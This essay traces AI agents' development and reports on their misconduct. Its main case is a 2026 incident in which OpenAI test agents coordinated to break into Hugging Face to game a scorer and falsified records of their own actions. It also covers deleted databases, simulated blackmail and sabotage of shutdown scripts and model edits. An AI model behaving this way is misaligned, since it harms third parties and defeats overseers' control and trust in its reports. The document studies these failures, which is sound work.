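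Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He meant agents that could work something like an employee or intern, and thought it would take about ten years to fix what they lacked, including the ability to keep learning. His forecast runs to 2035, so it is too early to tell whether it was too optimistic. It hasn't proved too pessimistic so far, since the models that Hong tested in November 2026 still fell short of an employee's standard. Karpathy and Altman could both be right, because agents can change how programmers work long before they can replace a programmer.

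Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, were among the furthest behind. Most participants in one forecasting panel expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it in April. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, though events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

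Forecasters also underestimated progress in computer use, though by less. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecaster expected the best OSWorld score to rise from 24.5% to 60% during 2025. It reached 72.6%, but only when Simular used repeated attempts. Even specialists who followed the field closely underestimated progress. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote predictions for 2026 on 14 January and found a month later that those for software were much too conservative.

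Most of these scores come from tests that a computer can grade, where reinforcement learning works best. They show that people underestimated how fast agents would become capable of such tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly people would use agents.

### Use at work in 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reports that in the third quarter 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

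These surveys cover AI in general, so they don't separate agents from chatbots. If employees count agents as AI, at most 16% use agents every day, and the true share is probably much lower. The Census figure is likewise an upper limit for companies. Neither survey can show whether AI users are switching from tools to agents, as Branwen predicted.

AI use has also affected profits less than one might expect from the test scores. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. By comparison, METR's time horizons would grow about sevenfold in a year at their recent pace.

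One reason for the gap is that companies need more than a 50% chance of success. Kwa argues that some tasks, where failure does serious damage or results are hard to check, need success rates above 98% to be worth automating. On the fitted curve for Mythos Preview, a 98% success rate corresponds to tasks of about eight minutes, compared with over 16 hours at 50%. METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure such high reliability, so the eight-minute figure is a rough guide. But it shows how an agent with a 16-hour horizon can still be too unreliable for a short payroll task.

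This delay fits both Branwen's exception for agents that are much worse than tools and Karnofsky's expectation that trials would come first, so it favours neither forecast.

### Attempts, capability and adoption

People tried to build agents far sooner than Karnofsky's argument implied, which fits the constant pressure that Branwen expected.

Capable agents came later than Branwen's argument about intelligence suggested. But once developers began training models to act, progress was faster than most forecasts with specific dates had predicted, at least in software.

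Adoption has varied by field. Programmers switched to agents within about a year of getting good ones, which is quick for a change in how people do skilled work. Most employees across the economy don't use AI daily, so the switch that Branwen predicted has barely begun.

How early or late all this seems also depends on the starting date:

| Event | Since 2012 | Since 2016 | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
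| First popular agent, March 2023 | 11 years | 7 years | 4 months |
| Agents useful in programming, October 2025 | 13 years | 9 years | 35 months |
| Unattended action as a default, August 2026 | 14 years | 10 years | 44 months |

Counting from 2012, agents came early by the standards of the time. Useful ones appeared about seven years before the earliest date in the Singularity Institute's range. But tools also look like a lasting default, because for most of the time before useful agents appeared, nobody had a general system to turn into one.

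Agents came later than Branwen's 2016 essay implied. With AlphaGo as an example, a reader could reasonably have expected general ability to come from systems that learned by acting. It came from text prediction instead, and useful general agents arrived nine years after the essay.

Counting from ChatGPT's release is the fairest test because the disagreement was about what people would do with general AI once they had it. In programming, people used it mainly as a tool for less than three years.

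## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The break-in is the most serious publicly known case of agents acting against their operators' wishes.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to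 40% of the tasks have this unintended flaw.

The agents exploited shared internal software, login details that had been exposed, and previously unknown security flaws to contact each other, reach the internet and finally enter Hugging Face's systems. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

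OpenAI said the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets.

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

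OpenAI had received earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using another message board, and advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI's repair of the service also erased the messages, and the company resumed testing on 7 July.

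### What the investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

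The original plan was a two-day visit. After a second visit, the investigators still had only about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly all the rest. Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that the investigators discovered the agents' large joint projects only on this third visit.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

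OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The number of messages is therefore much more certain than the findings about motive.

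### Cheating a check that did not exist

Within about four hours of setting up the board, the agents had a method of producing the correct flag for any ExploitGym task and had confirmed that it worked, so a need to steal the answers doesn't seem to explain why they broke into Hugging Face. They didn't rely on the method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way.

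OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, but instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scoring worked.

Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most gave several reasons.

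| Reason in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

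About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. Still, two-thirds of the agents sought credentials or computing resources for general use, which looks like pursuing an instrumental goal. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them pass.

### Doubts, refusals and sacrifices

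The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

At least one agent described another agent's uploads as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Neither report gives the number of refusals. At most about 50 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have had other reasons.

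Other agents could override such doubts. One agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, although the second had no authority to give it.

In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first obeyed. Yet the second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and helped to start the attack.

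Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the rest. They ran experiments on the scorer or on their own target programs, knowing that these experiments could end their attempts and leave the results useful only to other agents. Many believed they would fail anyway because they had already seen a flag obtained by the shortcut, so it often seemed to them that they had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to take part. Another promised to run an experiment but backed out when it judged the benefit to the group too small.

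OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents in training had also found unapproved ways to communicate, and training had rewarded the results. That would explain why the agents started using the message board so readily, without assuming they had any loyalty to other AIs beyond what training had made useful.

### Deceiving the scorer but seldom people

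The agents worked hard to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain altered entries, and as far as the investigators could tell, all the alterations were small tests. The agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors read different records.

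Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. In the clearest cases, agents gave malicious uploads innocent descriptions so that Hugging Face wouldn't notice them. No agent in the transcripts warned a human about the attack, and only three to six considered reporting misconduct. One of them found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

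This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people investigating an attack may have to rely on the same records that an agent falsifies for a scorer. The agents could also ignore people for most of the attack because hardly anyone was watching, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if someone had tried to stop them.

### OpenAI's explanation and response

OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents' willingness to adopt each other's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore

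(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and join in.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made such actions more likely. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents searched for forbidden routes more and more often.

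OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives customers. It now estimates that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on this test. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what to look for.

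OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It isolated its tests more strictly and began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that lack authority.

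### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

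According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total only $400,000, so the orders could matter much more than the fines.

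Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings in May and June support this, at least for the breakdown of isolation, but they didn't show that agents would attack another company on this scale. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

### A step towards takeover, or a badly run test

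Cotra wrote in a personal blog post that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company, where agents would keep a hidden operation running, bring newer models into it and gradually gain control as people handed them more work. She thought agents would probably be capable of starting such an operation within six months. Platformer reports that her post added to a debate about whether lawmakers should find ways to slow the development of the most advanced models.

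Earlier reward hacks usually involved one agent and lasted minutes or hours. These agents worked together for days, sought access that might be useful later, and took risks for each other. From 13 to 19 July, after the period that Cotra and her colleagues studied, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. That makes Cotra's scenario more plausible, because it begins with agents compromising their developer.

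On the other reading, the agents were trying to pass a test under bad incentives and weak isolation. Astral Codex Ten carries a statement that the incident is a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, similarly observes that agents can pursue authorised goals by unauthorised means when evaluators reward the result and don't police the method. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as here, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

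This second reading explains the agents' motives better. They had no evident aim beyond the test, and when Hugging Face cut off access, some waited for it to return. "More than 50%" is also an impression that isn't based on any scale, and the remainder would include a sustained effort to hide from people. Cotra agrees that the agents' lack of interest in humans was one of the most comforting facts about the incident.

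But bad incentives also arise outside tests of hacking. In May, an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on web pages it couldn't open tried to break through its internet restrictions. Another agent, which lacked a protein file, left a note asking other agents for it. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore relevant even to agents that haven't been told to hack. Developers give agents impossible tasks by accident, and an agent that is only trying to finish its task can still do serious harm.

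### What a tool could have done

If the same research model had been only a tool, it could still have studied a program and written out an attack for a person to try. It couldn't have used the message board, so each copy would have worked alone. A person would have had to use somebody else's login details, on the model's advice, to enter Hugging Face.

The model might still have cheated, because training that rewards a passing score could teach a tool to present a flag obtained by a shortcut as the result of a real attack. But unless a person carried out something worse, the harm would have been a misleading test result.

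Human review would have been imperfect protection, but a long attack gives reviewers more chances to refuse a command. At the overall refusal rate of 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, a reviewer who judged 20 dangerous commands independently would have about a 5% chance of approving them all. At the 5% refusal rate late in a session, that chance would be about 36%. The real chance would be higher, because someone who approves the first command without reading it will probably do the same with the next.

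Human review would also have made the test impractical. If 10,000 agents each proposed 1,000 commands and a person spent ten seconds on each command, the work would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years for one full-time employee. Automated review is much faster. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its review system for coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Automated review would therefore have kept some of the protection of a tool AI while letting the agents work unattended.

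Karnofsky's plan required first testing a model only as a tool. That would have left out much of what OpenAI wanted to measure with ExploitGym, because a model has to run an attack, see why it fails and try again to show how capable it is. A developer who wants to know what an agent can do eventually has to let it act, and the safety of the experiment then depends on how well the agent is isolated.

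## Which of the predicted dangers appeared

Long before agents worked, people in the debate predicted six main ways they would do harm, and by late 2026 there was evidence on all six. In the grades below, "deployment" means ordinary use by customers or inside companies. An incident during a test counts as a test even if the agents reached other people's systems, as they did at Hugging Face. Instrumental goals have two rows because agents have sought access for a single task far more often than they have sought lasting power.

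| Predicted danger | Grade | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that take effect before anyone can stop them | Seen in deployment | Coding agents deleted live databases |
| Misuse by operators | Seen in deployment | Attackers used a coding agent for espionage |
| Instrumental goals: access or resources for one task | Seen in deployment | An agent used a key it found on its user's computer |
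| Instrumental goals: lasting power or survival | Seen only in tests | Models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them |
| Deception of overseers | Seen in deployment | A coding model hid faked solutions from users |
| Resistance to shutdown | Seen only in tests | Models sabotaged a script that would have switched them off |
| Disastrously literal reading of instructions | Not seen | None |

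### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had a "code freeze" in force, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he did. The agent may have made up the claim, or it may have lacked information about the recovery options.

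Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its recovery system. It also began work on a mode that would limit the agent to planning and chatting, so that users could choose to use it as a tool.

A similar accident in April 2026 hit PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. It was using the Cursor editor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds:

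1. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with login details.
2. It found a token, a digital key to PocketOS's account with the cloud provider Railway, stored on the user's computer.
3. It used the token to delete a storage volume, on the guess that this would affect only the staging copy.
4. Railway's programming interface carried out the command immediately. The volume held the live database.

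Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. In the meantime, PocketOS's founder spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

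The founder blamed Railway more than Cursor, and Railway's account partly supports this. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface had no such delay. The token also gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, which gives people time to catch a bad deletion without making the agent wait for approval.

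Both agents later admitted their mistakes in detail. These admissions are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model's explanation may not match the process that caused its mistake.

### Operators with bad intentions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign. Tests suggest that agents will also help with more ordinary crimes. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 ran on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his start-up. At his request, it sent 11 investors a notice that the company had $180,000 to distribute. It then found a $35,000 payment to the founder in the company's files, and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice yet.

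The agent kept helping the founder. It drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and it removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice, and in a third it went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors.

A tool could have written the same emails for the founder to send, so the ability to act added little to this fraud. That ability matters more in a crime that takes thousands of steps, such as breaking into many networks, because an agent can replace skilled accomplices who might refuse to help or tell others. Karnofsky had expected misuse to be the main danger of a powerful tool, so cases like these don't support either side in his disagreement with Branwen.

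### Access to finish a task

Agents have repeatedly taken access or resources that nobody meant them to have. In a small example from real use, the PocketOS agent used a stray token. A more elaborate case occurred in July 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

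In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

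The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some of the prompts contained errors. But Scientific American reports that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

In all these cases the agents sought access to complete their current task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. It published the report before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents collected credentials for later use, though even those agents had no evident aim beyond their test.

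In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment. They could withdraw without explanation and remove private information, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important.

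### Hidden shortcuts and false reports

Deception has a longer record in ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

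METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and believes that most of the public ones happened in real use. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's published safety documents account for 21 of the incidents, probably because of how much Anthropic discloses, and a company that published nothing could have had similar incidents that don't appear on the list.

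The finding that monitoring could have caught every case depends on what the monitor can read. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have raised the alarm almost immediately. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor can read the equivalent of those notes.

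For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intend, but "scheming-related" also includes behaviour that was not covert. In some incidents, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. People tend to post transcripts that surprise them, so the collection can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often.

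More calculated deception has appeared in simulations. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove certain internal features from another model. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to the removal and lost the argument. It then replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the procedure appeared to work but changed nothing, and reported success. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked detailed questions.

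Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did something similar in one. None of the other ten models did so in 200 runs, although many of them openly blocked or altered the work without permission. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work only slightly more often in those runs than in the rest, so it's unclear whether it would do the same in a real laboratory.

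### Blackmail in simulated companies

The best-known test of whether agents will harm people to protect themselves dates from June 2025. Anthropic had 16 models from several developers play "Alex", an agent that could read and send emails at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a rival company asks Alex for confidential blueprints.

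The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each version 100 times per model. These five show the range:

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaked blueprints, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
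| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once. The harmful behaviour therefore needed a cause.

GPT-4.1's results closely fit the old argument about instrumental goals. The model blackmailed the executive when its replacement would have worked against its goal, but almost never when the replacement had the same priorities. The argument doesn't explain why Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive in both cases.

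One objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had revised them repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, and had removed the harmless options. For example, employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive in time. The emails also put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have led a model to treat blackmail as the expected next step in the story. Anthropic acknowledged these problems and said it knew of no model behaving this way in real use.

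In a further experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but this result does not support the objection that models blackmail people only because they recognise a test. The study is good evidence that models could choose serious harm under pressure, but poor evidence of how often they would.

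The nearest known case in deployment is milder. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions for personal use. The agent submitted code to the charting library matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision.

### Training that stopped the blackmail

Anthropic later worked out a likely cause. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with. When the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, however, it seems to have fallen back on pretraining, which included science fiction about machines that turn on people. It also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude,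 as if it no longer connected the role with its safety training.

The researchers tried several remedies on older Claude models and measured how often, on average, the models misbehaved in three scenarios. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

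The most efficient remedy was to train Claude on sample advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, a situation quite different from the test. This cut Claude's misbehaviour to about zero with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test. The sample advice had been rewritten to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

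A low score on this test doesn't prove that a model is safe elsewhere. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. Models given the advice training did better on an audit too. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for new scenarios in which later models misbehaved, and still found some.

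### Switching off a model in mid-task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. It gave models a series of maths problems and instructed them to allow the machine to be shut down. After the third problem, they saw a message saying that asking for the next one would trigger the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the shutdown every time they had that instruction.

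Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through a similar test 1,000 times with each set of instructions. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next step triggered the shutdown.

| Instructions | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
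| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

Attempts to hand in answers early also counted as failures, so Gemini's 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the problems or save its work. The fourth row is the best evidence against a drive to survive, because the model complied even though the threat was greatest there. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the same instructions. Even so, 1,000 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

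Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. The two groups largely agree that the models were trying to complete a task, and Palisade never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this was the danger people had predicted. The commenter argued that an AI doesn't have to value its own survival to resist shutdown if being turned off would keep it from finishing its task. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning might apply only to the current task, and would not show that training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. They disagreed mainly about the future. The commenter expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning until instructions could no longer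 override it.

Peer preservation has also appeared in tests. Fortune (2026) describes University of California experiments in which models acted to protect other models.

### The flooded room and the faked test

Soares's enchanted broom floods the room because raising the chance of a full cauldron from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to its score, and the flood subtracts nothing. Its programmers could instead use

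score = *P*(full) − *c* × water damage

where *c* sets how much damage counts. The broom would then stop if *c* × damage came to more than 0.009. But it might still knock over a lamp or trap someone behind a door, and the programmers would need another term for each of these.

Language models mostly avoid this failure because they learned from human writing what people usually mean, so nobody has to write out the exceptions. In 2023, a commenter in the discussion that West started predicted that a robot run by a language model would fill a cauldron sensibly and stop when asked. The accidents since then have come from agents guessing wrong or taking forbidden shortcuts, which they can do even when they understand the request.

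Reward hacking can look like misunderstanding from the outside. For example, a user might ask for a program that squares numbers and test it on 3 and 5. The model could write one that returns 9 for 3, 25 for 5, and nothing useful for any other number. That program passes both tests, but the model may still understand what squaring means.

In real use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the problem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Anthropic's admission of this. Users also reported that the model hid such code in other files. If it had simply misunderstood the task, it would have had no reason to hide the code.

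In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) prefers the older comparison and calls the agents in the British exercise genies. After reading their prompt, he argues that they found loopholes and broke no rules. That may be true of the prompt's wording, but an agent that invents people to pressure a maintainer, then edits its posts when challenged, is doing more than innocently following a badly worded instruction.

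Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, as they did in DeepMind's shutdown test, but they help less when a model has correctly interpreted the user's intent and training has rewarded it for taking a shortcut. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

### Did acting add the danger?

Models became much more capable during the same years they became agents, so either change could explain a rise in incidents. A good experiment would give one model the same tasks with and without the power to carry out its decisions, then measure the harm. A second experiment would give weaker and stronger models the same permissions. The available evidence only approximates these experiments.

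The findings of Kutasov and colleagues come closest to the first. Safety training that was adequate for chat failed when the same model had tools. But the cause was a gap in training that developers could narrow. In one experiment, adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were not useful for the requests.

The case against agency is more direct for accidents. A tool would have printed the PocketOS deletion command, and nothing would have happened until a person ran it. How much this protects depends on the person. In Anthropic's permission experiment, testers approved about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, so removing such reviewers would increase the number that ran by only about 16%. A person who has to copy and run a command may take more care than one who clicks "approve". People also run far fewer commands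 in a day than an agent does, so there are fewer chances for a disaster.

More capable agents aren't reliably more dangerous when their permissions stay the same. GPT-4.1 blackmailed people far more often than the older GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so less often than Sonnet 3.6, and Anthropic has since largely eliminated the behaviour in more capable models. Training seems to matter more than capability. But capability limits the harm, since a model that can't write working attack code can't break into servers, whatever its permissions.

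*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that the two causes can't be separated, because training a model to be more effective also makes it more driven. Reward hacking partly supports this, since much of it comes from the same training that made agents useful. The flattery in GPT-4o shows that training on a bad score can make a chatbot harmful too. To trace causes more precisely, METR has proposed that researchers remove parts of the training data and see whether the misbehaviour disappears, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

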